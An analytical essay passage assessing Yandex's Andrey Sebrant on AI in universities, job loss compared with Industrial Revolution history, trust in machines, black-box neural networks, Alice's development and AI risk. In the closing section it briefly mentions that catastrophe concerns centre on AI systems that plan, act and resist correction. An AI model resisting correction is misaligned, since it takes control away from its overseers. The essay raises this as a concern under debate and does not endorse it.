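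State funding is a more likely cause than fear of rivals. HSE University's *University Life in Partnership with Artificial Intelligence* links the university's plans for AI in teaching to its strength in the field, for which it had received the highest grant in Priority 2030, a government programme for universities. ITMO's course for lecturers was part of a ministry project. Anisimov thinks a shortage of workers is also pushing universities to train people for specific jobs.

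Sebrant could say that most of these changes are still changes of content, and some plainly are. HSE has a service that generates lectures and tests for professional courses, and the head of the company that helped build it promises a course in 15 minutes, according to HSE University's *HSE to Entrust Routine CPD Programme Development to AI*. The service makes traditional courses faster to produce but leaves their format the same. ITMO and HSE are also unusually rich and ambitious. Across the country, only 14% of universities and research organisations had approved rules for using AI by September 2026, although 65% already supported its use in research papers, as Antonina Sergeeva (2026) reports in *Только 14% вузов и научных организаций установили правила работы с ИИ*. Sebrant's prediction, if it holds anywhere, probably holds at the other universities.

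ITMO's model is harder for him to dismiss because it could fix the fault he found in "startup as a thesis". With a list of competencies and levels, examiners could give the delivery app's creator credit for databases and still send them to learn statistics. According to ITMO, strict government standards for degrees hold such a model back. Sebrant didn't mention these standards, which a university would still have to follow even if it lost half its applicants.

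## Does he expect society to adapt or to be disrupted?

Sebrant expects both. He thinks societies, like universities, change when the economy leaves them no choice, and that some people lose their livelihood while their children end up better off. He made this argument in the interview of about 2021, when the ITMO.NEWS interviewer raised talk of a new Luddism, named after the English workers who smashed textile machines in the 1810s. People were saying that every new delivery app eliminated ten food stalls nearby. Sebrant replied that critics had been repeating this for hundreds of years, and compared the stalls to farms:

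1. Farming once occupied about 80% of the population. In developed countries it now occupies less than 10%, who feed everyone else and export food as well.
2. Some people suffered, but "there was no moral catastrophe", and those who moved to the cities lived richer and more interesting lives than their ancestors behind the plough.
3. Small shops are going the same way, and it won't happen in an instant.
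4. So society will cope, and the shopkeepers' children may think of shopkeeping as we think of ploughing from childhood until death.

Sebrant acknowledged that some people suffered from the change and "hit the bottle because horses got replaced by machines". He also described feeding the country as part of the peasants' ethics, so by "moral catastrophe" he may have meant a collapse of society's values rather than widespread suffering.

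Even so, it is a strange comparison to offer a Russian audience. About 80% of Soviet citizens lived in the countryside in the 1920s. The state then forced peasants off their own plots and into large collective farms, and millions died in the famine of 1932–33. Sebrant could fairly blame Stalin rather than tractors, but that would mean the outcome depended on what the government did as well as on the technology, and his argument doesn't mention governments.

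### Who paid for the first machines?

Britain's experience fits his view better, at least on farming. *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021) puts the agricultural share of England's population at three-quarters in 1500 and 45% on the eve of the Industrial Revolution. In the United States, farming still employed 53% of workers in 1869. Because the decline was so slow, many farmers' children could choose other work without their parents having to leave the land.

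Handloom weavers, who wove cloth at home, fared much worse. In the 1770s they earned about as much as farm workers. New spinning machines then made yarn cheap, merchants needed more people to weave it, and weavers' pay rose sharply. The higher pay encouraged inventors to improve the power loom, which could do the same work for less. Weavers' earnings collapsed after about 1800, while farm wages in Lancashire held steady. Weavers still made up 10% of the male workforce in 1820. Many stayed because weaving was what they knew. Those who left often moved into other hand trades, such as knitting stockings, and pushed down pay there too.

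A food stall that loses its customers to an app is more like a weaver than a farm. In lace-making, machines benefited different people from those they harmed. Thousands of women made lace at home, each at about five meshes a minute. By the 1850s, steam-powered machines made 40,000 a minute, and lace cost one two-hundredth of its old price. The women lost their work, while the men who ran the machines had a trade union and earned good wages.

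How workers did on average is more disputed. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (what pay could buy) rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, real wages rose by 123%, faster than output. Sebrant's long-run optimism was therefore justified, but wages began to catch up only after 1840, when someone who had started work at ten in 1790 would have been sixty.

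Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, used newer data and found a smaller gap. He put the rise in output per worker at about 38% over the same sixty years, and argued that labour's share of national income had hardly changed. Profits grew mainly at the expense of landowners' rents. He also estimated that such fast population growth would have cut wages by about a quarter in earlier times, so on this account early industrial workers were lucky to get even a small rise.

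Both historians still describe decades in which living standards barely improved. Crafts adds that productivity grew slowly in this period, so the period can't show what happens when a new technology raises productivity quickly at workers' expense, which is the usual fear about AI. This is a problem both for people who use the Industrial Revolution as a warning and for Sebrant, who said that "the story repeats itself".

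### What if it takes five years?

Sebrant's argument depends heavily on the change being gradual. Suppose people in a trade work for forty years and their ages are evenly spread, so that 2.5% of them retire each year. If nobody replaces them, the trade will halve in twenty years without anyone losing a job. If it has to halve in five years, only 12.5% of the original workers will have retired, and another 37.5% must leave in mid-career. Those workers will still need an income, even though their children may be glad not to take over the shop.

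He gave no reason to expect the slower pace. A tractor reached a farm only after a factory had built it and the farmer had saved up for it, whereas a company can send new software to millions of phones overnight. The best reason for expecting a slower pace may be that managers and the public are reluctant to trust machines, which Sebrant regards as a fault. If he persuaded them to overcome that reluctance, the shopkeepers would have less time to adapt.

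The farming comparison also assumes that people who lose one kind of work will find another. Factories and offices needed the people who left the land, because machines could do only part of the work. The horses in Sebrant's example had no other work to move into, and the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 25 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. People can learn far more than horses can, but this protects them only while there are things they do better or more cheaply than machines. Leonid Lozner, a co-founder of the software company EPAM and another physicist who went into technology, is gloomier than Sebrant. Nasha Niva used his words as the headline of its interview with him, *Many people will become unnecessary*.

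### Doors without walls

When ITMO.NEWS asked how technology was changing the structure of the world, Sebrant answered "transparency", meaning that anyone could now speak to millions. He called this a redistribution of power. He compared the media to clerks who used to let some people through a door and keep others out. Now the clerks "stand at the door, but there are no longer any walls around", and he said they stopped mattering when Donald Trump got a Twitter account.

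Companies could still control what people posted and saw online. Twitter banned Trump in January 2021 and let him back in November 2022, after Elon Musk had bought the company. Even without a ban, a social network's software determines which posts most people see. Sebrant's employer, Yandex, has a similar power. At the March 2023 meetup, his colleague Krainov told ITMO.NEWS that Yandex used neural networks to condense a product's reviews into one summary, so that shoppers needn't read them all. This is convenient, but a shopper who reads only the summary won't know what it left out. It also matters who owns such a company. When Yandex split up in 2024, The Bell reported that most of the business stayed in Russia under new shareholders.

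Sebrant was more cautious about money. He described the central bank as one of a government's main instruments and said cryptocurrencies were starting to encroach on it. He didn't think they would succeed, though he enjoyed watching the struggle. A government has a strong advantage because it can demand taxes in its own currency, which gives everyone a reason to hold some.

He had less sympathy for people who want to stop technological change. He said that at several Western conferences, respected intellectuals had called for a halt to Facebook, Google and even programming in general, because otherwise society would change forever. He agreed that it would. He thought they wanted to preserve their society no matter what, even though it no longer fitted its economy. He doubts that human development has a pinnacle, and they reminded him of the Marx–Engels–Lenin Institute in the Soviet Union,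 where he had heard that communism was that pinnacle and that only small improvements would follow.

He may be right about that, but people can defend liberal democracy without thinking it a pinnacle, as long as they think it is better than what is likely to replace it. The idea that a society must give way once it no longer fits its economy is itself very close to Marx's.

Even if change is unavoidable, it may not be good, and people may still be able to steer it. Governments influenced the changes that Sebrant treats as natural. Allen notes that the English poor law paid men to stay in the countryside, which slowed migration to the towns. In 1833 Parliament banned children under nine from most textile mills, and the mills kept operating. Few of today's critics want to abolish programming. Sebrant's reply to those who would stop everything doesn't address someone who wants a different version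 of the new society, such as one where delivery firms insure their couriers or social networks explain how they rank posts.

Sebrant admits that nobody knows what will happen next. That is a good reason to doubt predictions of ruin, and equally his own confidence that what happened in farming will happen again.

### Why does adoption take so long?

In the lecture of about 2017, Sebrant asked why robots hadn't replaced us yet, and answered that people find it hard to accept machines that learn. ITMO.NEWS reported that he thought the reasons were mostly psychological rather than economic or technical. By early 2018 he gave more weight to the technical side, since a system can't learn without enough data, but he said the psychological problem remained even where the data existed.

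One was the boss who lets a system choose only from decisions he has already approved. Another was the press. Sebrant didn't want to be too hard on journalists, but he complained to ITMO.NEWS that because of them every fault in a machine became "a world-shaking event". The third was Kahneman's point that critics treat machines as gods. Only Sebrant's account of his conversation with Kahneman is public, but the remark fits Kahneman's long-standing argument that simple formulas often predict better than experts do.

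Suppose doctors miss ten tumours in every hundred and a machine misses six. Anyone who rejects the machine because it isn't perfect is choosing four more missed tumours. This is the mistake Kahneman had in mind. But a hospital might still have good reason to hold the machine to a higher standard. A careless doctor harms only their own patients, while a faulty program used in three hundred hospitals makes the same mistake in all of them. Patients also know whom to blame when a doctor gets it wrong. A manager who must answer for a system's decisions isn't irrational to want to approve them, at least at first.

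Public attitudes to AI also vary more than a general human reluctance would suggest. ANR-Lab, a research group at HSE University, cites a 2025 survey by the public relations firm Edelman in which 72% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. The difference might reflect what people have seen AI do, or whom they expect to benefit from it. Low trust doesn't always keep people away from useful tools, either. Four months after the launch of ChatGPT, ITMO.NEWS cited a survey by the professional network Fishbowl in which nearly 30% of respondents already used it at work. Fishbowl's members are probably keener on new tools than most people, but these users hadn't needed years to get over a psychological barrier. ChatGPT was free to try, and they could check the results themselves.

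### Three hundred numbers

The ITMO.NEWS interviewer then suggested that people also distrust neural networks for being "black boxes" whose results even specialists often can't explain. Sebrant called this a psychological issue too, and used Yandex's 300-number search vectors as his example.

In a simplified version of such a search, the engine might turn a request for cheap flights to Sochi into three numbers, (0.9, 0.1, 0.4). It has already turned a page about low-cost air tickets to the Black Sea into (0.8, 0.2, 0.5), and a page on the history of aviation into (0.5, 0.9, 0.1). To compare the request with a page, it multiplies the first numbers together, then the second, then the third, and adds the results. The ticket page scores 0.94 and the history page 0.58, so the ticket page comes first, even if it doesn't contain the word "flights".

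The search engine is hard to explain because the numbers in its vectors have no names, so nobody can readily say what a value such as 0.9 stands for, even though anyone can check the multiplication. As Sebrant said, nobody can picture a space with 300 dimensions, but that isn't the source of the difficulty. A household budget with 300 lines is also a point in 300-dimensional space, and an accountant can explain it easily because each line has a name, such as rent or bread.

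His other defence was a comparison with the smartphone. He had asked his lecture audience whether they understood the wave function of an electron, the piece of quantum physics that a phone's chips depend on. Very few did, and the rest were happy not to know as long as the phone worked. But physicists do understand it and can calculate how a transistor will behave, and engineers can trace a fault in a chip. The people who build a large neural network are often as puzzled by it as its users are. The economist Jakub Growiec goes further, writing in *The Best of All Possible Worlds* (2025) that "nobody truly understands" what happens inside modern AI. This is a little too strong, since researchers can trace parts of it, but it is closer to the truth than the smartphone comparison.

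The comparison also assumes that users can tell whether the technology works. They usually can with a phone or a search engine. If the top result is useless, they try the next one. But a patient gets one treatment and never finds out how another would have gone. The harm may also take years to appear, as Sebrant recognised when he said that medical systems need to learn from long-term outcomes.

In the 1990s, American researchers trained several systems on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One system produced rules that people could read, including one that treated asthma as lowering the risk. Patients with asthma had died less often because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. A hospital that relied on the rule might have sent these patients home. A neural network trained on the same records was more accurate, but the researchers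 decided not to use it on patients because they couldn't see whether it had learned the same rule, which could have killed people.

Sebrant could make a better defence. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and medicine accepts such drugs when trials show that they help. A hospital could test a neural network the same way, by comparing patients whose doctors use it with similar patients whose doctors don't. The comparison would let the hospital use the network safely without knowing how it works, but it takes time and money, and the need for it isn't psychological.

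### What became of Alice?

Sebrant's forecasts for Alice in early 2018 were cautious, and most have held up. Assistants now routinely return to earlier topics, which he had expected to take years. Usually, each time the user writes something, the program gives the model the conversation so far as well as the new message. If a woman returns to the subject of her husband after ten messages about fishing, the model can still use her first question. This takes a lot of computing power, as Sebrant said, but the problem wasn't "entirely computational", because it also took better model designs.

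He also expected Alice's two modes to merge, one that chatted and joked but was bad at answering questions and one that searched but was dull. Yandex's *Alice, what's new?* (2025) announced a version called Alice AI that answers in a single chat with text, pictures, videos and information from Yandex Maps.

Sebrant told ITMO.NEWS that users also complained about Alice speaking to everyone the same way. He correctly predicted that personal versions would take more than two years. In October 2025, years after that period had ended, Yandex was still promising that Alice would "soon" remember a user's schedule and send reminders.

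Developers have since found a way around building 50 million assistants. ChatGPT, for instance, uses a shared model and gives it saved notes about the person it is talking to. CNews reports that Yandex's new experimental model uses 80 billion parameters, or connection strengths, at a time. At one byte each, 50 million copies of those parameters alone would fill 4 billion gigabytes. A two-kilobyte page of notes on each user would take 100 gigabytes in total, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

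In 2026 the harder question is how much Alice should do without asking. Yandex is building AI agents, but Computerra's *ИИ-агенты Алисы* (2026) reports that the company doesn't yet plan to put full agents in its smart speakers. The owner of a speaker without a screen has little chance to notice a wrong order before it goes through, so caution would be sensible. That caution would also make Yandex much like the boss in Sebrant's story, who wouldn't let the machine decide for itself.

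### "When will robots enslave humanity?"

Questions about robots enslaving people amused Sebrant at first and then annoyed him. In 2017 he complained that people constantly talked about being enslaved by AI without noticing that they already used it every day, in search engines and card payments. He doesn't discuss the possibility of an AI catastrophe at length in any of the lectures or interviews described here, though he may have done so in his podcast. The abstract of his 2024 lecture at the University of Belgrade doesn't mention risk either.

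His impatience is understandable, since the question assumes the answer and leaves little to say except a date. But the safety of card payments doesn't tell us much about more capable machines. A fraud detector only decides whether to block a payment, while people who worry about catastrophe are mostly thinking of systems that can make plans, act on them and resist correction. Engineers in Sebrant's own circles were discussing this. In *Building AI Safely*, Vardanian (2025) reproduces an interview he gave on the subject in 2018, during a LessWrong meetup on the ITMO campus. LessWrong is an online forum where people had debated the risks of AI for years.

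Sebrant could also discuss dangers far less extreme than enslavement or a robot uprising. At a seminar reported by HSE University, Aleksandr Khomyakov described people who play video games all night for the emotional experience, and suggested that this could encourage the development of lifelike characters that players become attached to.

Sebrant and Growiec both start from the fact that people can't fully explain what neural networks do. Sebrant thinks we can live with this as long as the machines work. Growiec is alarmed because the networks' abilities keep growing while, in his view, nobody can control what happens inside them. Sebrant's attitude is reasonable for a phone, which its owner can replace if it stops working, but much less so for a machine that could do irreversible harm the first time it fails.
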